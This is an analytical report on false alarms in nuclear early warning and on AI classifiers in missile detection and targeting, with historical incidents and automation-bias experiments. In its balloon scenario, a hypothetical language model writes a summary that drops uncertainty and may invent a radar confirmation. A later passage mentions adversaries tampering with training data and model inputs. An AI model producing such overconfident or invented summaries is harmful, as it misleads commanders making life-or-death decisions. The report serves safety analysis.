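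The most famous case of this kind occurred on 25 January 1995, when Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway's coast to study the northern lights. A Russian radar detected the rocket, which early in its flight resembled a missile launched from an American submarine. Even a single missile could have been meant to blind Russia's radars with a high-altitude nuclear explosion before a larger attack. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the radar crew.

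The doubts ended when the radar track showed the rocket heading away from Russia. By then the warning had reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used, for the first time, the briefcase that connects him with his military commanders. There is no public Russian record of what the commanders told him or how seriously he took it, so the claim, often made in popular accounts, that he was minutes from ordering a strike is unconfirmed. He may have been exaggerating a routine consultation.

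### What an AI model would probably have changed

A modern AI model might have prevented some of these alarms, but it would not have affected the causes of others. The judgements below are inferred from the alarms' causes because the original sensor data are not public.

| Cause | Alarms | Probable effect of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Natural signal | Moon, 1960 | No difference |
| Natural signal | Sunlight on clouds, 1983 | Helpful if trained on similar reflections |
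| Test data | NORAD, November 1979 | Worse |
| Hardware fault | Chip, June 1980 | No difference |
| Real object misjudged | Rocket body, October 1979 | Helpful |
| Real object misjudged | Soviet exercise, March 1980 | Slightly helpful |
| Real object misjudged | Research rocket, 1995 | No difference, possibly worse |

The Thule radar had been running for only a few days, so a model trained on its data would probably have had no example of a moonrise to learn from. Once engineers knew about the problem, they could solve it with a simple filter. Machine learning is much better suited to recognizing sunlight on clouds, because the reflections vary widely and a satellite records huge numbers of them. But the 1983 alarm came from a new system and a rare alignment of the sun, the clouds and the satellite. A model trained without an example of that alignment could have given the false launch a high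 score, and Petrov might have found it harder to dismiss the alarm.

The false alarm of November 1979 came from simulated data designed to resemble a Soviet attack. Developers have no recordings of a real attack, so they would have to train a model on similar simulations. Such a model would probably have classified the 1979 data as a typical attack with high confidence. Officers found the error by comparing the warning with the raw sensor data. Software could make that comparison faster without AI.

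The June 1980 fault occurred after NORAD's computer had analyzed the data, so a better model in that computer would have sent its correct results through the same bad chip. A model at the receiving end might have flagged the numbers as nonsensical, but people noticed the problem within minutes, and the error check that NORAD added is cheaper and easier to test than a model.

AI can help more when sensors have detected a real object. Software could match a radar track with a catalogue of objects in orbit and flag a falling rocket body within seconds. In March 1980 it might also have narrowed down the possible landing area, although little data is available early in a flight. In 1995 the missing information was a notice that someone had failed to pass on. Without it, an unusually large research rocket might have looked more like a submarine's missile than anything else in the training data.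 The next section covers a similar problem, the balloon that crossed North America in 2023.

### Good judgement or good backup systems?

Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. Hart and Goldwater took a similar view of the June 1980 false alarms, concluding that the electronics produced false information but people evaluated it correctly.

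In both November 1979 and June 1980, American officers could compare the alarming display with data from satellites and radars that showed no attack, as they were meant to under the rule of dual phenomenology. If they had seen only NORAD's processed message, they would have had much less reason to doubt it. The numbers in June 1980 would still have made no sense, but the test data in November 1979 formed a plausible attack. Independent sensor data therefore explain the American outcomes better than exceptional judgement does.

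Procedures deserve less credit than equipment, because they sometimes escalated the response to a false alarm. Strategic Air Command's crews started their engines in June 1980 because the duty officer followed the rules, and the aircraft in the Pacific took off because of a conference meant to end the incident. These precautions still had a purpose, since bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape a real attack. Commanders can also recall bombers after take-off.

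Petrov's case is the best evidence for human judgement. The radars could not yet have detected missiles launched from the United States, so the lack of a radar detection proved little when he made his report. He relied mainly on his sense of how a nuclear war would start, which could also have misled him, because a real attack might begin with a few missiles aimed at command centres. A different officer might have passed on the warning, and the radars might have shown the alarm to be false minutes later. At Thule, where no second radar was yet working, staff deserve the credit for noticing that a prediction was missing.

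The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, thinks officials were too reassured by these outcomes. If a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis, commanders might have launched the bombers or done something worse. He also thinks that blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape let the organisation avoid asking why its system was so easily disrupted. The test data that got through in March 1980 and the repeat of the chip error in June support this view.

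The investigators disagreed about how dangerous the American alarms had been. Hart and Goldwater denied that the country had come close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980, while GAO told Congress in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The known actions support the senators on the narrow question of a launch, because nobody asked the president for a decision. The command posts were confused for a while after deciding that the data were false, and the senators asked whether the posts could have handled a real attack during that time, a separate worry that has received less attention.

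### What the record leaves out

These cases cannot be used to calculate a reliable rate of false alarms. They became public because they triggered visible actions, leaked to the press or later attracted researchers. An alarm that an officer dismissed in seconds would usually leave no public record. The public did not learn of the 28 May 1980 warning for decades, and censors removed large parts of Brown's memos to Carter before their release.

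The warning systems were also changing. Routine conferences were nearly three times as frequent in early 1980 as in 1979, and the senators do not explain why. NORAD fixed the specific faults of 1979 and 1980, but GAO found in 1985 that false events "have not stopped". The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued without setting off alerts. Russia has published no counts comparable to the American ones, so there could have been anywhere from a handful to hundreds of alarms like those of 1983 and 1995.

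## How a model could take a weather balloon for a missile

An AI model might mistake a weather balloon for a missile, much as the Thule radar, whose designers had not allowed for the moon, mistook the moon for a missile attack. The case is hypothetical, and there is no public record of it happening. It is plausible because a balloon is a real object, so it could cause a false alarm even when every sensor is working. Weather services release nearly 1,000 balloons a day worldwide, according to a World Meteorological Organization figure cited in Glesby and Lackenbauer's *Revisiting the February 2023 Incidents Concerning High-Altitude Objects over North America* (2025).

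### How much the objects differ

A weather balloon is about 1.5 metres wide at release and drifts with the wind, which can carry it at over 400 km/h in a strong jet stream, according to the National Weather Service. It climbs about 300 metres a minute and is 6 or 7 metres wide when it bursts at around 30 km. An intercontinental ballistic missile passes that height about a minute after launch. Its warheads then coast high above the atmosphere, as the Congressional Budget Office's *National Cruise Missile Defense* points out. A cruise missile is in effect a small pilotless jet. Lewis and Postol calculated the range of one, the nuclear Tomahawk, for speeds of 55% to 75% of the speed of sound and heights from sea level to 6 km.

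| | Weather balloon | Intercontinental ballistic missile | Cruise missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | That of the wind, occasionally over 400 km/h | About 25,000 km/h once its motors burn out | Roughly 650 to 900 km/h |
| Height | About 30 km, after 100 minutes | Over 1,000 km at its peak | Usually below 6 km |
| Heat | As cold as the air around it | Exhaust that satellites can detect from 36,000 km away | A small jet engine |
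| Radar size | 0.01 to 1 m² | 0.01 to 0.1 m² for a warhead | 0.01 to 0.5 m² |

The radar sizes are rough estimates, because the real ones are mostly secret and change with the angle and the radar's frequency. The sizes overlap so much that a model could not tell the three apart by size alone.

The clearest difference between a balloon and a ballistic missile is heat. In the short infrared wavelengths where hot exhaust is brightest, a balloon well below freezing gives off less than a watt. Reflected sunlight might add a few hundred watts by day, but a large rocket's exhaust gives off about a million watts. Speed would also rule out a ballistic missile, since between two radar scans 12 seconds apart, a balloon in a 100 km/h wind moves about 330 metres and a warhead more than 80 km. A balloon could pass as a ballistic attack only if the satellite and the radar were both wrong and their errors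 were consistent with each other.

A cruise missile is easier to confuse with a balloon. A balloon spends its first 20 minutes at heights where cruise missiles fly, and a satellite may not detect the heat of a small jet engine, so speed is the main difference left. Cruise missiles are also likely to evade the radars built to track ballistic missiles, according to Breaking Defense's *Costs of cruise missile defense may top benefits, suggests CBO* (2021). The range of the radars that can detect them depends mostly on the radar's height. The curve of the Earth hides a missile flying at 100 metres from a radar on a tower 700 feet up until the missile is about 100 km, or seven minutes' flight, away. A balloon at 5 km comes into view at about 350 km and may stay in view for hours. That would give the crew plenty of time to recognise it, but they couldn't wait that long if they feared it was a cruise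 missile.

### One balloon, from echo to summary

A weather balloon off the coast of Alaska might be climbing past an altitude of 5 km in a 100 km/h wind, with a metal-coated instrument box hanging below it. A radar pulse that hits the box returns as a faint echo. The echo's direction and delay give the box's position, and a slight change in frequency gives its speed towards or away from the radar.

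Radar software would usually discard the balloon's echo. It filters out anything slower than a set speed, called the velocity gate, to remove birds, rain and other clutter. The balloon reaches the next stage only if someone has lowered the gate or the wind is unusually strong.

Tracking software then works out which echoes belong to the same object. It predicts where the object will be at the next scan and adds the echo nearest that point to the object's track. Suppose the balloon's second echo is too weak to register, and the software adds an echo from a flock of birds 3 km away. The track now shows an object covering 3 km in 12 seconds, which is 900 km/h, about the speed of a cruise missile. A faulty clock could produce the same result. If it stamped the two scans 1.3 seconds apart instead of 12, the 330 metres the balloon moved between them would give a calculated speed of about 900 km/h.

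A third scan would normally show that the software had wrongly joined two echoes into one track, because a missile would have moved another 3 km. Engineers can make the software wait for several consistent echoes before it reports a track, but this delays the warning. Waiting would not reveal the clock error, which would repeat at every scan. The software could detect that error by comparing its calculated speed with the much lower speed indicated by the echo's frequency, but only if someone had programmed it to.

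The track now goes to an AI classifier as a short list of features: 900 km/h, 5 km up, small on radar, no visible exhaust. Say that the classifier has three labels, "cruise missile", "aircraft" and "bird", and gives them raw scores of 3, 0 and 0. A common formula turns raw scores into percentages:

P(cruise missile) = e³ / (e³ + e⁰ + e⁰) ≈ 91%

The formula uses only the differences between the scores. If the object resembled none of the labels and the scores were −7, −10 and −10, the result would still be 91%. Because there is no label for a balloon, the formula has to divide the full 100% among the wrong labels. The pump-fault network in the US nuclear regulator's study had the same weakness.

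The 91% also can't be read as the chance that the track is a missile, because it depends on how common missiles were in the training data. If half of the training tracks were missiles, the 91% reflects a base rate of one half. If only 1 in 10,000 tracks over Alaska is a missile (an illustrative figure), Bayes' rule changes the odds from 10 to 1 in favour of a missile to about 1,000 to 1 against.

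With an alarm threshold of 90%, the track still sets off an alert. A language model might then summarize it for a commander as "probable cruise missile approaching Alaska". That summary leaves out that the speed came from two echoes, that no other sensor had confirmed it, and that the classifier could not have returned "balloon". A language model can also add false details, and the worst one here would be a radar confirmation that never took place. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* lists confident false statements among the hazards of using AI in nuclear command.

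The US Navy has already made a similar mistake with an aircraft. In December 2024, an American carrier strike group attacked Houthi targets in Yemen for the first time, and the Houthis fired back with drones and cruise missiles. Within hours of the American attack, the crew of the group's cruiser, USS Gettysburg, mistook an American fighter for a cruise missile and shot it down. They also fired at another and narrowly missed. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the system that identifies friendly aircraft was failing, the watch team did not know it was down, and the link that shares tracks between ships and aircraft had been dropping out. The investigators still blamed the captain, because the information on board as a whole did not support firing. The published account does not mention AI, but a classifier would have depended on the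 same inputs. Unless it also received data on the state of the equipment, it could have treated a missing friendly signal as evidence of an enemy.

### What happened when NORAD changed its filters

In late January 2023 a Chinese surveillance balloon about 200 feet tall crossed Alaska and western Canada and drifted over the United States. A fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. Officials then disclosed that four similar balloons had come near American territory between 2016 and 2020. NORAD had failed to detect them and learned of them from intelligence agencies.

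NORAD responded by making its radars more sensitive to small, slow objects. General Glen VanHerck, its commander, said in the Department of Defense's *Off-Camera, On-The-Record Briefing* (2023) that the radars filter by speed and NORAD had adjusted some of the velocity gates. His deputy told a Canadian parliamentary committee that a lower gate risks more false contacts, since radar can pick up birds and possibly even windblown dust (testimony on openparliament.ca). In remarks broadcast by CNN (2023), John Kirby of the White House explained the sudden rise in sightings by saying "we're looking for more".

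Fighters shot down three more objects, off northern Alaska on 10 February, over the Yukon on the 11th and over Lake Huron on the 12th. VanHerck said the objects had a very low radar cross-section and moved at essentially the speed of the wind. Nobody took them for missiles, and he judged that none posed a threat of attack. The government shot them down because they might hit an airliner or be spying. The White House later said they were probably harmless commercial or research balloons. According to Task & Purpose, one theory is that the Yukon object belonged to a hobby club in Illinois. Searchers found no debris from the Alaskan one.

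As with any alarm threshold, raising a velocity gate removes more false alarms but misses more real objects. If 5 balloons and 500 flocks of birds cross a radar's area in a day, a gate at 150 km/h might remove them all, including a balloon that someone ought to look at. A gate at 70 km/h might let through the 5 balloons and the 50 fastest flocks, and a gate at 40 km/h might let through nearly everything. No setting separates the balloons from the birds, because their speeds overlap. A model that also used data on how each object moved could do better, but so could a much simpler program that compared each slow track with the wind forecast and the times of scheduled balloon launches.

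The new setting also affected how people interpreted the sightings. On 12 February Melissa Dalton, a senior Pentagon official, said that the radar changes might partly explain the increase. The next day Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, told reporters that there was "some sort of pattern" and that he did not think it was a coincidence. There probably was a pattern, but NORAD's adjustment to its radar is enough to explain much of it. A model trained to look for unusual activity could have made the same mistake and reported a surge in intruders if it had no record of the radar change.

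The track over Lake Huron shows how hard it can be to tell whether separate radar contacts are the same object. The day before, radar operators had lost a contact over Montana around sunset, and fighters had failed to find it. Hours later an intermittent contact appeared further east. VanHerck thought it was probably the same object but said NORAD had not confirmed this. Software would have had to make the same guess, and showing the contacts as a single line on a map would have hidden the fact that the link was a guess.

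People still misidentify objects near the ground. In February 2026, US border officers near El Paso fired a military laser at what they took for a drug cartel's drone. It appears to have been a metallic party balloon, according to NPR (2026), whose source said the officers shot it down. But the Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that the shot missed, and that two weeks later the military used a laser on a drone belonging to the border agency.

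### Training for an attack that has never happened

Developers of a missile classifier can train it on plenty of launches, including tests, space rockets and conventional missiles fired in wars, but they have no recording of a nuclear attack. A test usually involves one missile or a few, launched from a known range with every sensor working. An attack might involve hundreds, launched from places where nobody has tested, while the enemy jams or destroys the sensors. Developers have to simulate those conditions.

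A real attack would be an extreme distribution shift, and NORAD's new filter caused a smaller one. A model trained on radar contacts from before February 2023 would have seen few slow objects, because the old filter removed them. After the change, it would have received them every day. Retraining it would also have been difficult, because someone has to label the examples and nobody knew for certain what the three objects were.

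It would be less of a problem if models reliably gave low scores to unfamiliar objects, but many do not. Take a toy classifier that has learned to separate slow aircraft from cruise missiles by speed v alone, in km/h:

P(missile) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(v − 500)/50))

The formula puts the probability of a missile at 50% for a speed of 500 km/h, 88% for 600 and 99.97% for 900. If a faulty radar reports 5,000 km/h, the formula gives a figure even closer to 100%, although no missile in the training data flew that fast. This is because it measures how far a reading lies on the missile side of a dividing line, regardless of whether the reading resembles the training data. Large neural networks draw far more complicated lines, but they can also give near-certain results for readings far from their training data.

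Developers can test a model's calibration by checking, for example, that about 90% of the tracks it scores at 90% really are missiles. A model may pass this test on data like its training data and fail when the data differ. Developers can also add a separate detector that marks unfamiliar objects, though it needs a threshold too. Software that ignored every unfamiliar object would avoid a false alarm from a hobby balloon but miss a new type of missile on its first flight, so it is sensible to send such tracks to a person with the reason attached.

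An adversary may also try to deceive the sensors or the model. Decoys are an old problem in missile defence, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors* describes a February 2026 request for cheap sensors that can tell decoys from real missiles. The Federation of American Scientists also describes tampering with training data and with the inputs to a model in use. Accidental shifts are usually unrelated to each other, but an adversary would look for inputs on which the model was confident and wrong, so a good average test score offers little reassurance against deliberate deception.

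### What the United States is building

Scharre and Depp (2026), two analysts of military AI, wrote in June that the Pentagon's work on AI in nuclear operations continues, for example in cyber security, but is "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. AI may still affect nuclear warning more than this suggests, because the same infrared satellites detect both short-range missiles in a regional war and intercontinental ones. Software bought for conventional missile defence can therefore end up in the nuclear warning chain without anyone having made nuclear AI a priority.

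The project most directly concerned with false alarms is Northrop Grumman's False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, which the company was developing for the Space Force in 2024. The software compares features of each track, such as speed, shape and altitude, with profiles of real missiles. If a track does not look like a missile, the software marks it as doubtful but still shows it to the operator, who decides. John Stengel, a director at Northrop, told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, and that developers must add other countries' new weapons to the training data as they appear.

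Reim reports in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that the software cuts false tracks from the main infrared satellites by 80%, and that the Space Force planned to start using it in 2025. Reim also reports about 1,200 false alarms for each real launch. An 80% cut would leave 240, raising the chance that a given track was real from 0.08% to 0.4%. Staff probably never have to deal with most of these tracks. Hayes reports six to 20 missiles on a quiet shift at Buckley, so 1,200 false alarms per launch would mean at least 7,200 false tracks a shift, whereas C4ISRNET reports that staff follow thousands of potential incidents a month. Reim's figure presumably covers tracks at an earlier stage of processing.

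In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, announced a more ambitious plan. In *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, DIU asks companies for software that combines radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. The software must produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) links the plan to wartime missile defence, where crews have to decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors.

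DIU requires some features that would have helped with the balloon. Alerts must carry a confidence score, a visible line of reasoning and a record of which data they came from. But the software must support "automated workflows" as well as ones with a person in or on the loop, and give high-confidence notifications about closely spaced objects even when the data are degraded. A developer could meet that last requirement with a better model or with an overconfident one. The five-second limit is compulsory, but the notice sets no maximum false-alarm rate, and proof of accuracy against realistic test cases is only a point in a bidder's favour.

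If the software is given intelligence reports that describe rising tension, it may already have raised its score to allow for that tension. A commander who doesn't know this may raise the estimate again for the same reason. If a crisis really multiplies the odds of an attack by 1,000, counting it twice would multiply them by a million.

In the largest project, the Pentagon's Space Development Agency plans to put at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit, at a cost of nearly $35 billion up to fiscal year 2029. One reason is that the older satellites may not be able to follow hypersonic missiles, which are dimmer and can manoeuvre. Each tracking satellite will process its own images. It will suppress the background, pick out possible missiles, and send down a two-dimensional track with the object's position, motion and brightness. Computers on the ground will combine tracks from several satellites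 into a three-dimensional one.

GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (January 2026) found that the agency developing the satellites had overestimated the maturity of some of the technology. Defence officials told the auditors that picking out targets in heavy clutter was the most uncertain part of the tracking system. The older satellites stay above one part of the Earth, but the new ones fly low and circle it in about 90 minutes, so the background behind each target keeps changing. In the demonstration phase, the sensors detected missile launches only after an operator had prompted them. The first satellite to receive its onboard processing software got it in March 2025, after almost two years in orbit. The next group of satellites, which began launching in September 2025, is the agency's first attempt to detect missile launches without a prompt, and the first of them went into orbit before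 ground testing was complete.

The agency answered that its contractors had shown several times that their algorithms could suppress clutter for a range of targets. GAO does not give false-alarm rates for those demonstrations. GAO also notes that several contractors use the same supplier for the infrared sensor and its algorithm. This lets them share improvements, but a flaw in the algorithm could appear on many satellites at once.

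AI is also spreading to systems that track aircraft from orbit. Space Systems Command, the Space Force's buying arm, intends to use it there to filter clutter on the ground.

### Would such software reduce false alarms?

A trained model should tell balloons, birds and missiles apart better than a fixed speed limit can, because it can weigh many features at once, and the three overlap less on six features than on one. Agahi suggests comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and using AI to spot odd readings from a faulty sensor. In the balloon's case, checking the sensor might have caught the bad clock before the classifier received a speed. The new satellites should help even without AI, because a rocket's exhaust is bright from nearly every angle, while sunlight glinting off a cloud is bright from only one.

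Software can easily cut false tracks by 80% if it is allowed to reject real launches too, so the figure must be judged together with the share of real launches that the software marks as false. The Space Force could measure both by running the software alongside the existing system, without showing operators its output, and comparing the results later. To show with 95% confidence that the software wrongly rejects fewer than 1 in 1,000 real launches, testers would need about 3,000 launches in a row without a mistake. At the rate Hayes gives for Buckley, that would take less than a year.

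Those would mostly be familiar missiles, however. To test the software on unfamiliar ones, developers could leave one type of missile out of the training data, then see how the model classifies it and record how confident it was in its wrong answers. They could do the same with balloons, altered filter settings and deliberately faulty clocks. Good results would be much stronger evidence for the software than its average performance on ordinary days. The Federation of American Scientists also wants tests with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, since an alert is only useful if they handle it well.

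Reducing false tracks may not reduce serious false alarms. Operators already dismiss nearly all false tracks, and the worst alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from test data and a faulty chip, which a track filter would not have caught. Serious alarms are also too rare to show quickly whether the software helps. If they still came at the rate of those years, about four in 18 months, and the software halved them, it would take about a decade of records to be reasonably sure that the drop was not due to chance.

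## How well people check the output of automated systems

Most of the AI tools that power plants, navies and warning centres use or plan to use leave the final judgement to an operator, as Northrop Grumman's track filter does. This protects against the software's mistakes only if the operator can recognise them. In experiments, people sometimes drop a correct answer because a machine contradicts it, or keep a wrong answer after a machine corrects it.

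### Why a check can fail

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, for example by treating a false track as a missile. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) cites reviews of earlier research, which found that wrong advice from a decision aid made people 26% more likely to decide wrongly.

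Repeated false alarms have the opposite effect. Staff come to expect that the next alarm will be false too, and they respond slowly or not at all, which engineers call alarm fatigue. Bayes' rule shows that this expectation is usually right, but acting on it can mean missing real faults. Suppose a detector catches 99% of faults but raises so many false alarms that staff dismiss one alarm in five without looking. They then respond to only about 79% of faults, whereas they would respond to 85% if they checked every alarm from a detector that catches 85%.

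Better software may reduce alarm fatigue but worsen automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. If a new model cut false alarms from 100 a month to 20, but its accuracy led staff to accept 5% of them as real instead of 1%, staff would still accept one false alarm a month.

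People also lose skills they seldom use. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked with the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles for more than 35 years, reports in *Patriot Wars* that operators who mostly watch an automated system are slower to notice problems and to step in. Some people may never acquire the skills. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* cites students who practised with generative AI and then scored 17% worse in an exam without it than students who had never used it. A warning officer who has always worked with an AI classifier could likewise lack the skills needed when it fails.

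Finally, even someone alert, skilled and sceptical may have no time to check an output, or nothing to check it against. Time pressure may also make people more inclined to trust a machine, but the evidence is mixed and the effect may depend on the task, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Each person did ten rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to look at each aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right and whether to describe its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

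People with some knowledge of AI changed their answers after AI advice 25% of the time, compared with 20% for those with the least knowledge and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, these figures include changes from wrong to right, so they don't show which group caught the most errors. The participants also got an average of only 2.65 of their five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

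In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were of similar age and had been to university. The results below come from the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer.

| | Cadets | Similar members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
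| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row adjusts for practice scores, knowledge of AI, trust in it, age and sex. Because there were only two possible answers, wrong advice could mislead only people who had first answered correctly. If participants' first answers were as accurate in the test as in practice, wrong advice overturned about one correct answer in nine among the cadets and one in three among the public. These estimates are rough, but they come closest to the situation of a warning officer who has correctly judged an alarm to be false and then learns that the software disagrees.

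Military training may explain the cadets' better results, but the study can't prove it. The cadets volunteered, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools were far more common. They were also students answering a survey for a small course bonus, with no lives at stake.

The effort needed to overrule a machine also affects how often people do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra work. If officers at a warning centre could confirm an alarm with one key but had to fill in a form to reject it, they would probably reject too few.

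### People also reject correct advice

Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and members of the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure probably overstates their distrust. It is based on about as many rounds as there were easy rounds with any AI advice, so it seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The researchers also caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, whatever they think of the AI.

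Rejecting correct output from an automated system, however, can be as deadly as accepting an error. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. The operators at Three Mile Island misread the state of their plant without any AI involved. Any fair test of an AI monitor has to compare its performance with that of the people who would otherwise do the job, including the mistakes they make.

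*Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* describes a 1991 experiment at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, where plant operators diagnosed faults on a full simulator of a pressurised water reactor. They diagnosed faults better with the help of DISKET, a rule-based program. This supports giving operators diagnostic software, but because the aid was working, the result doesn't show whether they would notice a faulty one.

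Operators' expectations could make them worse at checking an AI's output. Andersen et al. (2018), in *Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control room scenarios*, examine two biases in experts: applying experience from a similar but different situation, and favouring evidence that fits an existing view. An operator who is already sure that a gauge is faulty might judge an AI's diagnosis by whether it agrees, and so accept a wrong one or dismiss a correct one.

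### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot system, which fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and ballistic missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen, although people were formally in control. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot, an arrangement known as having a human "in the loop". In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is only "on the loop" and a launch goes ahead if the operator hesitates.

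On 22 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a descending aircraft could meet them. The Tornado's identification system also had a fault that its crew didn't know about, and the Patriot battery lacked the codes for a second identification mode that all coalition aircraft used.

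The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, but had done little to teach them to recognise false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry thought they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with that picture. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado changed course. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found no negligence because the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement.

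Commanders then put the launchers on standby so that someone could check again before any shot. This precaution failed in April. According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track, and the battalion's tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile found a US Navy F/A-18 while searching for the nonexistent target.

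The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different account from Central Command, which concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. If so, their agreement would have been weak evidence that it was a missile, since they were probably relying on similar radars and the same software.

Such mistakes were likely because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot protected. Patriot engaged all nine and hit at least eight. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The board found that the largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks but not skies with many friendly aircraft, and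 it recommended giving operators more control.

American policy already required "positive human control" of such weapons. In Hawley's experience this often meant little more than having someone at the console, and Hawley calls an automated system with a badly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". How well people check a system also depends on their organisation. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and concludes that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways.

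### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, as the United States and Israel began a war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Most of the detail comes from more than two dozen current and former US officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*.

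The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main US targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes there by 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to that database. The military prepared targets using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images with other intelligence. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school. Central Command's commander said humans kept final authority over targets.

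Officials attribute a narrower role to AI. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

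If the officials are right, this was an error of omission: staff took the lack of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound. Nobody from the teams that work to prevent civilian harm had reviewed the site. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and it has reportedly found some anomalies already. The function could catch other outdated entries, but it could also give staff another reason not to check for them.

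### Which remedies have measured benefits

One common proposal is to show how uncertain the AI is. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a reactor display that offers several possible diagnoses, each with a confidence level and reasons. The display also shows whether a faulty sensor could be responsible and how long the operators have before the reactor trips. Cho and Lee have not reported a test with operators. The top diagnosis appears at once, but the alternatives and confidence levels appear only when the operator selects it. Busy operators may never select it if they are as reluctant to make an extra effort as the people in the data-labelling experiment.

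People can respond to information about reliability. In Kahn and colleagues' study, cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. But the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. A warning officer might trust a badly calibrated confidence score much as the cadets trusted this description.

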